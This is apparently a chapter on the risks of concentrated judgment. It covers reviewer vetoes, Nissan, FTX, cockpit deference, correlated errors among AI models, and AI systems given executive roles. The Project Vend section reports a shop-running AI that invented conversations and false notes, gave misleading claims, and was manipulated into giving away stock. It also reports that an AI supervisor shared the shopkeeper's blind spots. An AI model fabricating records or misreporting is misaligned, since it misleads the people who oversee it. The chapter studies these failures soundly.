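Sah extended the analysis to committees by asking how many of n members should have to approve a project. A simple majority is best when members are as likely to reject a good project as to accept a bad one, and accepting every project would break even. The committee should require more approvals if accepting every project would lose money, or if members are more prone to accept bad projects than to reject good ones. It should require fewer if accepting every project would make a profit.

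A committee needs unanimity only when it is small and the projects are poor. Otherwise, adding two members raises the best threshold by one vote, so a committee judging poor projects should require a fixed number of votes beyond a simple majority, not a fixed extra share. In the example with fivefold losses, a committee of three does best when it requires all three votes, and a committee of five does best when it requires four. Requiring all five would reduce the value per project from 0.29 to 0.16, because one mistaken member could then block a good project.

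These results assume that reviewers who disapprove say so. Suppose the second of two reviewers is afraid of the first and vetoes only half of the projects they disapprove of. With fivefold losses, the value per project falls from 0.095 to −0.13. The second reviewer would have to veto at least 79% of the projects they disapprove of for the pair to break even. A timid second reviewer still helps a little, but the organisation may take larger risks because it believes it has a working check.

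### Nissan under Carlos Ghosn

Nissan, the Japanese car maker, had a board, auditors, a legal department and a whistleblowing system. Renault rescued the company in 1999 by buying 36.8% of its shares, and sent Carlos Ghosn to run it. He became Nissan's chief executive in 2001, took charge of Renault as well in 2005, and became Nissan's chairman in 2008. Prosecutors arrested him in Tokyo in November 2018 on suspicion of understating his pay in Nissan's annual reports. A committee of four outsiders and three of Nissan's independent directors investigated how the company was governed. Nissan's *Special Committee for Improving Governance Report* (2019) named the concentration of authority in Ghosn, especially over appointments and pay, as the main cause.

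Nissan's board had authorised Ghosn to set each director's pay, including his own. Nissan's *Improvement Measures Status Report* (2020) explains that nobody else limited his pay because he also ran Renault, the largest shareholder, which in effect decided the maximum Nissan could pay its directors in total. He therefore controlled both the total and how it was divided. According to Nissan's corrected accounts, his pay over nine financial years was about ¥21.2 billion, of which the company had disclosed ¥8.8 billion.

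Ghosn alone decided appointments to top management. According to the committee, he put the legal, personnel and secretarial departments under a trusted colleague, Greg Kelly, and a few others. When auditors or accountants asked about a payment, these people said it was a "CEO matter". Witnesses told the committee that people who objected lost their posts or were transferred.

Until June 2018, Nissan's board meetings lasted less than 20 minutes on average. The committee found that Ghosn disliked questions there and sometimes called directors to his office afterwards if they had spoken up. Japanese companies like Nissan also have statutory auditors to monitor the directors. Ghosn did not reappoint the ones he considered fussy, and he told a staff member to look for auditors who would not voice opinions.

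Each of the other departments saw only part of what was happening. The accountants noticed some payments, but these were small by Nissan's standards and the secretariat would not explain them. The legal and internal audit departments could not pursue their doubts because their department heads appeared to have approved the requests. A Dutch subsidiary paid for homes for Ghosn in Rio de Janeiro and Beirut. Nissan left this subsidiary out of its consolidated accounts and so audited it less closely. Whistleblowers' reports went to people who worked under the chief executive.

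Fear was one reason for the silence. Another was that many employees revered Ghosn for saving the company and trusted him to protect it from the French government, Renault's largest shareholder. The check that finally worked bypassed the normal channels. In 2018 a whistleblower went to a statutory auditor, who investigated quietly and did not tell the new chief executive, Hiroto Saikawa, until about October.

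Most of these findings concern personal gain, which is more an abuse of power than an error of judgment. But the committee also found that Nissan had no planning department and that Ghosn set its strategy practically by himself. His sales and profit targets exceeded what the company could achieve, and nobody felt able to say so. The committee thought the resulting cost-cutting had presumably weakened training and quality control, and might have contributed to a scandal over vehicle inspections. It did not test that claim, and a board that debated his plans might have chosen similar cuts.

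Ghosn rejects this account. In an interview reported in Fortune's *Carlos Ghosn* (2019), he blamed his arrest on "plot and treason" by Nissan executives. He later jumped bail and left Japan. Fortune (2020) reported that at a press conference in Beirut, he accused prosecutors, officials and Nissan executives of conspiring to prevent closer integration with Renault. He also said that he had always acted with the board's full authority, according to Gardner Web's *Outside Panel Says Ghosn Had Too Much Power at Nissan*. The Los Angeles Times commentary *Carlos Ghosn strikes back, and it’s only going to get worse* (2020) describes him showing internal documents, signed by executives and directors, that seemed to approve his financial arrangements, but calls his answer to the charges the weakest part of his presentation.

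Nissan's version warrants caution because the committee did not interview Ghosn or Kelly and relied largely on an internal investigation. The officer who led that investigation took her instructions from Saikawa, who had himself signed documents about Ghosn's treatment after retirement. Nissan was also a defendant in the criminal case. In 2022 a Tokyo court convicted Kelly over pay disclosure for one year and acquitted him over seven other years. Ghosn escaped before a Japanese court could try him.

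The signed documents fit either account. If the directors signed because they were afraid of Ghosn, their signatures show only that the formal vetoes existed. If they signed freely, they shared responsibility for the decisions, and Nissan is a weaker example of concentrated judgment. The committee's evidence about short meetings and replaced auditors makes fear the more likely explanation. Fear is also compatible with an executive plot, since colleagues who are afraid to object openly have a reason to act in secret.

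The committee made 38 recommendations, most of them designed to make a veto safer to use. It wanted independent outside directors to form a majority of the board, chair its meetings, and fill every seat on the pay committee. It said the chief executive should hold no post at Renault. Internal auditors who suspected top management should report only to the board's audit committee, which should also receive whistleblowers' reports. The committee suggested a board of about 11, large enough to share the work but small enough to decide quickly.

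Nissan adopted the new committee structure on 25 June 2019. After a magazine report that month, investigators found that staff had falsified the date on which Saikawa cashed in a bonus linked to the share price, overpaying him by about ¥96.5 million before tax. The audit committee concluded that he had not known. The board discussed his responsibility in September, and he agreed to repay the money and resigned as chief executive. The new board could therefore hold a sitting chief executive to account, but it acted after journalists had raised the matter, and Saikawa was much weaker than Ghosn had been.

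### FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had far fewer formal checks than Nissan. It collapsed in November 2022, and John Ray, who had supervised the bankruptcy of the energy company Enron, took over as chief executive. *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions* (Ray, 2022) divided the business into four groups of companies, all controlled by co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried, who owned between 53% and 90% of the main company in each. *FTX’s new CEO worked on Enron’s bankruptcy but he’s still never seen* (Chapman, 2022) reported that many of the companies had never held a board meeting.

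Outsiders had invested a great deal of money, but about 600 of them shared roughly a quarter of the main exchange. None owned more than 2% of any of the four groups, so no single investor could outvote Bankman-Fried, and each had little reason to pay for a close inspection. Alameda Research, a trading firm he owned 90% of, had lent him $1 billion. Ray had no confidence in the accounts, which did not record what the exchanges owed customers who had deposited cryptocurrency.

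In testimony to Congress that December, Ray (2022) said that FTX's collapse appeared to stem from the "absolute concentration of control" in a very small group. He had been in charge for about a month, and his investigation was still under way. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, so FTX is mainly evidence that missing vetoes make theft easier, and weaker evidence of what an honest founder with the same freedom would have done.

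### Captains and first officers

Airline cockpits are a better test of whether people challenge someone senior, because two trained pilots see the same instruments and share the consequences of a mistake. They normally take turns flying, and the pilot who isn't flying monitors the other and has a duty to point out errors. The captain does this when the first officer flies and can take over the controls, but when the captain flies, a subordinate has to do the checking.

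The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, studied 37 serious accidents between 1978 and 1990 that it had blamed at least partly on the crew. Its *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) found that the captain was flying in 30 of them (81%), although captains fly only about half of all flights. Captains may take the controls in bad weather and normally steer on the ground, so the investigators removed every accident in which such circumstances could explain who was flying. The captain was flying in 13 of the remaining 15. If captains and first officers had been equally likely to be flying, the chance of the captain flying in at least 13 of the 15 would be about 1 in 270.

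In 31 of the 37 accidents, a pilot failed to notice or challenge a colleague's error. The errors that most often went unchallenged were captains' failures to act when the situation called for a decision. An omission may be especially hard to challenge because there is no clear moment when the captain has done something wrong.

Inexperience and unfamiliarity with the captain may have made it harder for first officers to speak up. Of the 32 first officers whose length of service was known, 17 were in their first year in the job. In 11 of the 15 accidents with suitable records, the pilots were on their first day flying together. At two airlines the investigators used for comparison, 7% and 30% of crews would be on their first day together on any given date.

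The study covers only a small number of flights, all of which crashed or nearly did, so it can't show how often a first officer's warning prevented an accident. It also counts failures to notice an error together with failures to mention it, so deference may explain only some of them. But poor monitoring also appears in other accidents. *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring* (Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues) cites an international review of 24 accidents in which crews unknowingly flew towards the ground. In half of them, the crew had not monitored the flight properly.

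Airlines had begun to respond around 1980 with crew resource management, which trains captains to invite criticism and first officers to give it. The American audit office, GAO, reviewed this training in 1997 and reported in *Human Factors* that pilots' performance had contributed to about 30% of 169 accidents involving major airlines between 1983 and 1995. In 2001, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of the training. They found that pilots generally liked it, learned from it and worked together better afterwards. They could not establish whether it had made flying safer, because accidents are rare and aircraft and warning systems were improving at the same time.

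Many airlines require the flying pilot to abandon a landing if either pilot calls for it. The first officer no longer has to persuade the captain on that one decision. A needless call uses some fuel and a few minutes, while a missed one may lead to the loss of the aircraft, so the rule fits Sah and Stiglitz's case for a second veto.

### When groups fail

Nissan's directors and auditors failed as a group. A defender of strong leadership could conclude that extra reviewers mainly cause delay and provide someone to blame, while a single leader at least knows who is responsible.

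Responsibility weakens when people share it. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students talking over an intercom heard another participant apparently have a seizure. Of those who believed that nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the fit ended, compared with 31% of those who believed that four others were listening. Reviewers can have a similar reason to relax. Sah notes that it is sensible for a reviewer to accept weaker projects if someone else will check them afterwards, but both reviewers may take this too far. If each approved 90% of good projects and 50% of bad ones, the hierarchy with fivefold losses would lose 0.22 per project, which is still better than one careful reviewer but worse than rejecting everything. Recording who approved what, and why, makes it harder for each reviewer to rely on the other.

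Delay can also cancel the benefit of a second veto. When gains and losses are equal, the hierarchy earns only slightly more than one reviewer, so it would lose its advantage if delay destroyed about 8% of the value of good projects. When a bad project loses five times what a good one gains, the hierarchy would still do better than one reviewer even if delay destroyed all the value of the good projects, though it would then lose money overall. Delay is therefore a strong objection to vetoes on routine decisions and a weaker one when mistakes do great damage, unless waiting itself does the damage, as it can in a war or a bank run.

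The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term groupthink in 1972 for a close-knit group's tendency to preserve its agreement instead of examining its plans. His best-known case was the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, when President John F. Kennedy's advisers approved a landing by Cuban exiles that failed within three days. Some advisers had doubts that they barely voiced. Janis chose his cases knowing how they had ended, and laboratory tests of his theory have since given mixed results. But groups can suppress their members' doubts, and when they do, they provide little more protection than a single judge.

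Kennedy responded by changing how the group worked. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, he asked many of the same people for advice, but he also brought in outside experts, encouraged his advisers to question one another and stayed away from some of their meetings so that they would not just follow his lead. Many of them at first wanted to bomb the missile sites, but after several days of argument, most supported a naval blockade. Kennedy still made the final decision, and none of his advisers could veto it.

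## Shared error: many decisions made by copies of one AI model

Kennedy brought in outsiders because he knew that his advisers might all think alike, but people who rely on the same AI model may not know that they do. Suppose a thousand town councils each buy software that decides which bridges to repair first, and every product runs on the same model. If the model underestimates the danger of a certain kind of rust, all thousand councils will put off repairing the bridges that have it in the same year. Each council can still overrule its software, but judgment about the country's bridges has become concentrated without anyone choosing it.

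A dominant leader is easier to notice than reliance on one AI model, because somebody has to appoint the leader or give way to them. One person can also attend to only so many decisions a week, so a leader's mistake usually appears in one place before it appears in another. Organizations acquire copies of a model through separate, sensible purchases, and all the copies can make the same mistake at once. A council that compared its decisions with those of neighbours using the same model would find agreement, and would probably feel reassured even if they were all wrong.

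Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Dependence on a few AI suppliers is a separate problem, because it would remain even if their models never made a mistake.

### What a group of judges is worth

The formula for the effective number of judges follows from how errors average out. Suppose n judges are equally reliable, each with an error variance of σ², and any two of their errors correlate at ρ. The average of their estimates then has an error variance of

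σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

The average of k fully independent judges would have an error variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the familiar formula:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Sixteen judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 are worth 16/8.5, or about 1.9 independent judges. Four such judges are already worth 1.6, so the other twelve add very little. The formula behind these figures comes from Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cautions that the formula describes the raw error of an average only if all the judges' errors vary equally.

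### Whether different models make different mistakes

Copies of one model are bound to share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025; not the team that compared groups of AI agents) tested whether models from different companies share them too. They studied more than 350 models, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. They compared each pair of models only on questions both had got wrong, because two good models will agree whenever both are right.

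When two models on the smaller leaderboard both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement beyond chance is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The study did not measure how often people choose the same wrong answers.

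More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On the smaller leaderboard, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement, compared with 2.2 points for having the same maker. On the larger leaderboard, the maker and the underlying design mattered more than accuracy. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes may overlap more.

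*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each model estimated the probability of "yes", and its error was that probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, and at 0.78 after Spiro removed 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to 3/2.54, or about 1.2, independent forecasters. Spiro gives about 1.3, which is the most that any number of models with this correlation could reach.

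Even perfect forecasters would share some of this error. If three of them give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads and it lands tails, their errors are identical, though none made a mistake. The 0.77 therefore probably overstates the models' shared faults. Bad luck would not explain all of the shared error, though, because all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points. Spiro cites earlier research in which people's forecasting errors correlated at only 0.1 to 0.3, but did not measure this for the people who answered the same 568 questions.

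*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of shared error also depend on the baseline for chance agreement and on the choice of models and questions. The test in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* holds up better than most on this point. Nine models judged whether one sentence followed from another. If their errors had been independent after allowing for each item's difficulty, a majority would have been right an estimated 94% of the time, but the actual majority was right only 72% of the time. An answer counted as right if it agreed with most of the 100 people who had labelled the item.

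### Whether the errors spread to people

Spiro's other two studies tested whether people had begun to copy the models' mistakes. One followed 179 Metaculus questions open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Between the beginning of November and the following February, the human crowd's forecasts moved slightly towards what the AI models would have predicted, but they also moved towards the truth, as one would expect when news arrives. After adjusting for that, the crowd moved about 0.2 points towards the AI for every 10 points between the AI's forecast and the crowd's earlier one, with a plausible range from 0.3 points away from the AI to 0.7 points towards it.

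That result is weak evidence of no effect. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed, and would have needed about 500 questions to do so reliably. ChatGPT had been available for only about two months when the later forecasts were recorded, and the AI forecasts came from newer models that nobody could have consulted at the time. Metaculus also attracts skilled forecasters, and it publishes a median, which a few copied answers would hardly move. The crowd had much less reason to copy the models than most users do, because it was more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best model.

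The remaining study compared the topics on which people and models went wrong. Before ChatGPT, their errors already had a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. On technology questions, both overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25 points. After ChatGPT, the correlation fell to −0.28, the opposite of what copying would produce. With five topics and only 60 later questions, the change could easily be due to chance. If the earlier match is real, the models probably learned these errors from human writing. In that case, a person who asks an AI for a second opinion may get a mistake that many people already make, stated confidently.

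### Theory and its critics

The formal argument against monoculture began with *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021). Earlier critics had worried mainly that a shared algorithm would handle a sudden shock badly. The paper showed that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse in ordinary times too, even if it is more accurate than any of the judges it replaces.

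In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates with its own judge or with an algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm used its own judge instead, it might hire a good candidate whom the algorithm had underrated.

An invented example shows how firms can end up worse off. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0. A firm's own judge puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Using one of the ranking models in the paper, a firm can expect to hire someone worth:

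| | Rival uses its own judge | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own judge | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then gets 6.18, slightly less than the 6.21 it got before the algorithm existed.

The loss in this example is less than 1%, and later theory suggests that such losses are often small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that, in the kind of hiring market it models, monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Raghavan has since criticized the case against monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes related work in which letting firms choose their own methods reduces total welfare by at most half from the best possible level.

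Hedden and Raghavan also reject the most common objection, that a shared algorithm shuts the same people out everywhere. If the number of jobs is fixed, the number of people without one is the same whether firms use one algorithm or many. A candidate the first firm passes over may be the best one left for the next. They add that a single algorithm can make bias easier to find and remove, since the results depend on one ranking that anyone with access can inspect.

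This reply is weaker where nothing limits the number of rejections. A thousand banks could all refuse the same borrower if they were free to lend less, and a thousand councils could all postpone the same type of repair. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) reports such overlap in an audit of nine commercial AI systems for text, images and speech, which failed or succeeded together more often than chance would predict. When one system improved, the gains went mostly to people whom the other systems already handled correctly.

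*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025) tested this worry against the opposite one, that equally accurate models disagree so much that a person's fate depends on which model an office happens to use. The study ran 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the instructions, and the results fell between the two extremes. The models were clearly similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person, and changing the instructions produced some variety even within one model. This is reassuring about people who can apply to many offices using different models, but it doesn't help those who face the same model at every office.

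Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously another objection, that a single system may stop exploring. Suppose people choose between two treatments by picking whichever has the better record so far. If the better treatment has an unlucky start, everyone who sees that record abandons it, and no new evidence can correct the mistake. If people instead form groups with separate records, some group will probably keep using it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, people who share one record are more likely to miss the better option than people divided into such groups.

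They reply that large online platforms already experiment deliberately, and that users who ignore recommendations also provide new evidence. They also find that a single system can do better than many separate judges if it pools their information. In simulated hiring, a system that averaged every firm's estimate beat both an ordinary shared algorithm and firms that judged separately. But this requires firms to keep producing separate estimates. If every firm dismissed its recruiters after adopting the system, there would soon be no new estimates to pool.

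### Using one AI to review another

Shared errors matter most when a company uses one AI to check another, as in the shop trial described in the next section, where one AI supervised an AI manager. Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers. A judge accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one, so it overrated weaker models, especially those from its own maker. It also underrated models better than itself, because it marked down correct answers that it didn't know. Such a reviewer can therefore miss a mistake it shares with the AI it is checking, and object to a good decision.

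Sah and Stiglitz's reviewers show how much protection this removes. When a bad project lost five times what a good one earned, two independent reviewers who each had a veto made 0.095 per project. If their errors correlate at ρ, both approve a bad project with probability 0.09 + 0.21ρ and a good one with probability 0.64 + 0.16ρ, so the value per project is

0.095 − 0.445ρ.

The pair stops making a profit when the correlation ρ reaches about 0.21. At 0.39, the average correlation among the nine judges, it loses about 0.08 per project. One reviewer alone would lose 0.35, so adding the second AI reduces the loss, but the company would do better to reject every project.

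Shared errors also make agreement poor evidence of correctness. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used ten AI judges to compare pairs of systems. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system looked significantly better until they accounted for the judges' shared errors. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that in a monoculture "systemic failure presents as successful corroboration", and advises treating unanimity on an ambiguous question as a possible warning sign.

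### What kinds of variety help

Rewording the instructions does little to reduce shared error. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, new wording, a different order of answers and more randomness left the panel's effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

Using models from different makers reduces shared errors more in some tasks than in others. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that uses AI to label products for online shops, combined 21 set-ups of models and instructions. Errors correlated at 0.53 between set-ups from the same model family and at 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new instruction. Among the nine judges the gap was much smaller, about 0.44 against 0.39, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. Even a different type of AI may not help much. *Decision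 Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two specialised scoring models and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one scoring model's confident errors.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number | Most that any number of judges could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro, forecasts | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
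| *SynthAVE*, shop products | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues, comparing systems | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

There is less evidence about data. None of these experiments trained models on deliberately different data to see whether their errors diverged. Giving models more to read when they make a decision seems to help. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a survey of people who build forecasting bots, in which bots that used more research sources scored higher in a tournament, with a correlation of 0.42. However, better-funded builders may both buy more sources and do other things well, and the survey measured the bots' accuracy, not whether their errors were independent.

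Human reviewers add the most independence. On the same tasks, nine models counted as 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges and ten people counted as 4.0 to 5.8. People share biases too, such as the preference for attractive candidates that Hedden and Raghavan note among hiring managers. A person who reads the AI's answer before judging may stop being independent. Hossain and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of cases with trusted answers, so an organisation can learn which mistakes its judges share before it relies on their agreement.

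### When one better judge beats many

Someone who wants a single AI in charge could accept all of this and still argue that one excellent judge is better than a varied group of mediocre ones. By the formula, this is often true. If each member of a group has a typical error of σ, the group's average has a typical error of σ/√k, where k is the effective number of judges. A single judge does better if its typical error is smaller than that. To beat sixteen judges whose errors correlate at 0.5, its typical error must be less than 73% of σ.

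Because k can never exceed 1/ρ, a single judge is more accurate than a group of any size if the judge's typical error is below √ρ times the members' typical error. This threshold rises with the correlation between the members' errors, from about 45% of their typical error at a correlation of 0.2 to about 88% at 0.77.

Experiments support this, though not always. The best of the nine judges scored 84% on one task, where the panel scored 78%, and 91% on another, where the panel scored 89%. On a third task they were practically equal. In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, firms hired the strongest candidates when they used the newest model from each of five companies, rather than a more varied mix of older and newer models. But the *SynthAVE* panel beat each of its members. The best judge is also hard to identify in advance. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored highest of the nine on one task and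 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another, and the researchers could tell only because they had the right answers.

A company can also give its best judge most of the weight and still listen to others. Adding a weaker adviser improves the result if the correlation between the two judges' errors is lower than the best judge's typical error divided by the adviser's. An adviser whose typical error is twice as large therefore helps if the correlation is below 0.5. If that adviser's errors are independent of the best judge's, the best weighting makes the typical error about 11% smaller than the best judge's alone. When the best judge is an AI, this favours taking advice from a person rather than from a weaker AI of the same kind, even if the two advisers are equally accurate.

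The case for one judge is weakest where many failures at once do more harm than the same failures spread out. Suppose a company has 1,000 branches that each face the same kind of decision every month. If local managers decide, and each is wrong 5% of the time independently of the others, about 50 branches fail each month, and nearly always between 30 and 70. If one AI decides for every branch and is wrong 1% of the time, only 10 branches fail each month on average, but the failures all happen together. No branch fails in 99 months out of 100, and all 1,000 fail in the other month.

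If the total harm is just the sum of the branch failures, the AI does a fifth as much harm as the managers. Now suppose that the company collapses when more than half of its branches fail in one month, and that the collapse adds a loss equal to D ordinary failures. The AI's average monthly loss is then equal to 10 + 0.01D failures, against 50 for the managers, so the AI is worse when D exceeds 4,000, which is four times the loss from every branch failing once. If the AI erred only once in 10,000 months, D would have to exceed about 499,000 for the AI to be worse.

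As with volatile founders, an investor with shares in many companies can accept this risk more easily than a country whose banks or hospitals all run on one model. Separate managers protect against it only if they are fairly independent. In a standard model of correlated errors, the chance of more than half failing in the same month would be under 0.1% if their errors had a correlation of 0.1. At a correlation of 0.2, it would be about 0.8%, nearly as high as the AI's 1%.

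The AI's failures do so much damage because every branch acts at the same time. If ten branches acted first and the rest waited a week, the company could catch many of the AI's mistakes while they were still small and keep most of the gain in accuracy. This works only when errors show up within the week. A town council that wrongly postpones a bridge repair may not discover the mistake for twenty years.

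## AI systems given the top job: what trials show

Since 2022, several companies and one government have given AI systems senior titles, and researchers have let AI models run small businesses with real money, where mistakes show up much sooner than they do with bridges. Most of these systems had less authority than their titles suggest, so it matters what each one could decide and who could overrule it.

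### Chief executives in name

In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, a November 2025 episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler, OpenAI's chief executive said "shame on me" if OpenAI did not become "the first big company run by an AI CEO". When the host, Tyler Cowen, suggested that he meant only parts of the company, Altman replied that he meant all of it. But he was describing a thought experiment in which he asks what would have to happen for an AI to run OpenAI much better than he does, and he uses the answer to plan how to organise the company. He did not appoint an AI or set a date, but he expected AI to do most of the work of running a sizeable division within a few years.

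Altman thought people would take longer to trust an AI chief executive than the AI would take to become capable, and he could imagine staying on as the public face. The business professors Nick Butler and Sverre Spoelstra object to this in *Will companies ever be run by an AI CEO?*, published in The Business Times. They compare it to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine that hid a human player, except that here a human would hide the machine. Altman would keep formal authority while the AI supplied the judgment, and outsiders would struggle to notice the change.

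Two companies have given AI systems the title of chief executive. In August 2022 NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese games company, made an AI program called Tang Yu the rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary. According to Mint, Tang Yu handles approvals and analyses risks. The drinks company Dictador gave the title to Mika, a humanoid robot that looks for potential clients and chooses artists to design bottles. Both systems remained under human directors, and Dictador has said its human executives make the major decisions. Butler and Spoelstra think both appointments were probably publicity stunts.

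The reported results do not show how well AI systems do the top job. An opinion column in Mint, which gives no source for its figures, credits Tang Yu with a 10% rise in NetDragon's share price over six months and a 15.6% cut in operating expenses. It also reports that revenue in the first half of 2025 was 27.9% lower than a year earlier, but attributes that to the market. Crediting Tang Yu with the gains but not the decline needs a justification. Easterly and Pennings could not separate skill from luck for most national leaders, even with years of data on each, so six months of one company's share price is not enough to judge Tang Yu's performance. Dictador's revenue grew more slowly than its industry's, but that is not a reliable measure of Mika's performance either.

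Skyfall, a start-up in Toronto and San Francisco, proposes a much larger transfer of authority. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) describes the company's plan, announced in July, to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million. An AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. People would sign the purchase documents, set up the bank account and file taxes. Skyfall had not bought a business when it announced the plan, so it had no results to report. Its main evidence was the AI's success at running a theme park in the computer game RollerCoaster Tycoon. Co-founder Sam Pasupalak told Forbes, in remarks that Gizmodo quotes, that this success gave the company confidence.

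Skyfall aims to double the business's revenue within six months and has promised to publish its failures too. Revenue is a poor target because an AI can raise it by selling goods below cost or spending heavily on advertising. The main check on the AI would be Skyfall, which built the system and wants the trial to succeed.

UNLEASH (2026) makes a different criticism, that a business this small has hardly any organisation to lead. No middle managers distort instructions, and no team quietly ignores a policy. The trial would therefore not test for the problem of filtered information, which did great damage under Mao and Saddam Hussein.

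### A shopkeeper that could not say no

Project Vend, which Anthropic began in 2025 with the start-up Andon Labs, gave an AI a less prestigious role with more real authority. A copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on the office messaging system. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and secretly posed as the wholesaler.

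Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a shop like this one. One customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. For a time it told customers to send money to a payment account that did not exist. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

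On 31 March 2025 Claudius invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. When staff objected, it tried to alert Anthropic's security team, then noted a meeting with that team that never took place. Claudius relied on its notes to remember anything but recent text, so a false note could mislead it later. Customers and staff could tell that the delivery promise was false because Claudius had no body, but they would have had more trouble spotting a false entry in its accounts.

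Claudius probably gave discounts too readily because, as Anthropic suspected, a model trained to be a helpful assistant gives in too easily to the person it is talking to. A human shopkeeper who wanted to be liked might have made the same mistakes. The trial showed that Claudius ran the shop badly with the tools it had, and Anthropic expected better tools and newer models to fix many of its faults.

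### An AI chief executive above the shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop improved in the second phase. Claudius ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. It could see what it had paid for each item, track its customers and compare suppliers with a web browser. It opened shops in New York and London, and rarely had a week with a loss. It also reported to an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions.

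Cash caught some of the old mistakes. Discounts fell by about 80%, the number of free items halved, and Cash refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently. But it approved about eight such requests for each one it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount gave up only part. Anthropic thought the business might have started to make money in spite of its chief executive.

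The supervisor missed other problems. An engineer proposed that the shop agree a price now for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January. Claudius and Cash were both ready to sign until another employee told them about a 1958 American law that bans trading in onion futures. On some nights the two AIs exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic points out that they shared many blind spots because they were the same underlying model, which fits the evidence on correlated errors.

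The clearest failure came during a vote on a name for the new chief executive. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for the same option. Claudius believed it, then announced that a member of staff called Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to restore Cash to the role. If an organisation lets an AI decide who is in charge, one convincing lie can put the wrong person in control.

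Procedures helped Claudius more than supervision did. Anthropic made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them to customers. The quoted prices and times went up, but they were more realistic. A separate AI for custom clothing also worked well, which Anthropic attributes partly to a clear division of roles. Both findings are tentative, because the model, tools, instructions and management changed over the same period, and customers had grown tired of pressing for bargains.

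Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the AI-run shop in their newsroom. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated the AI into giving away its entire stock.

### A store, a café and a dismissal

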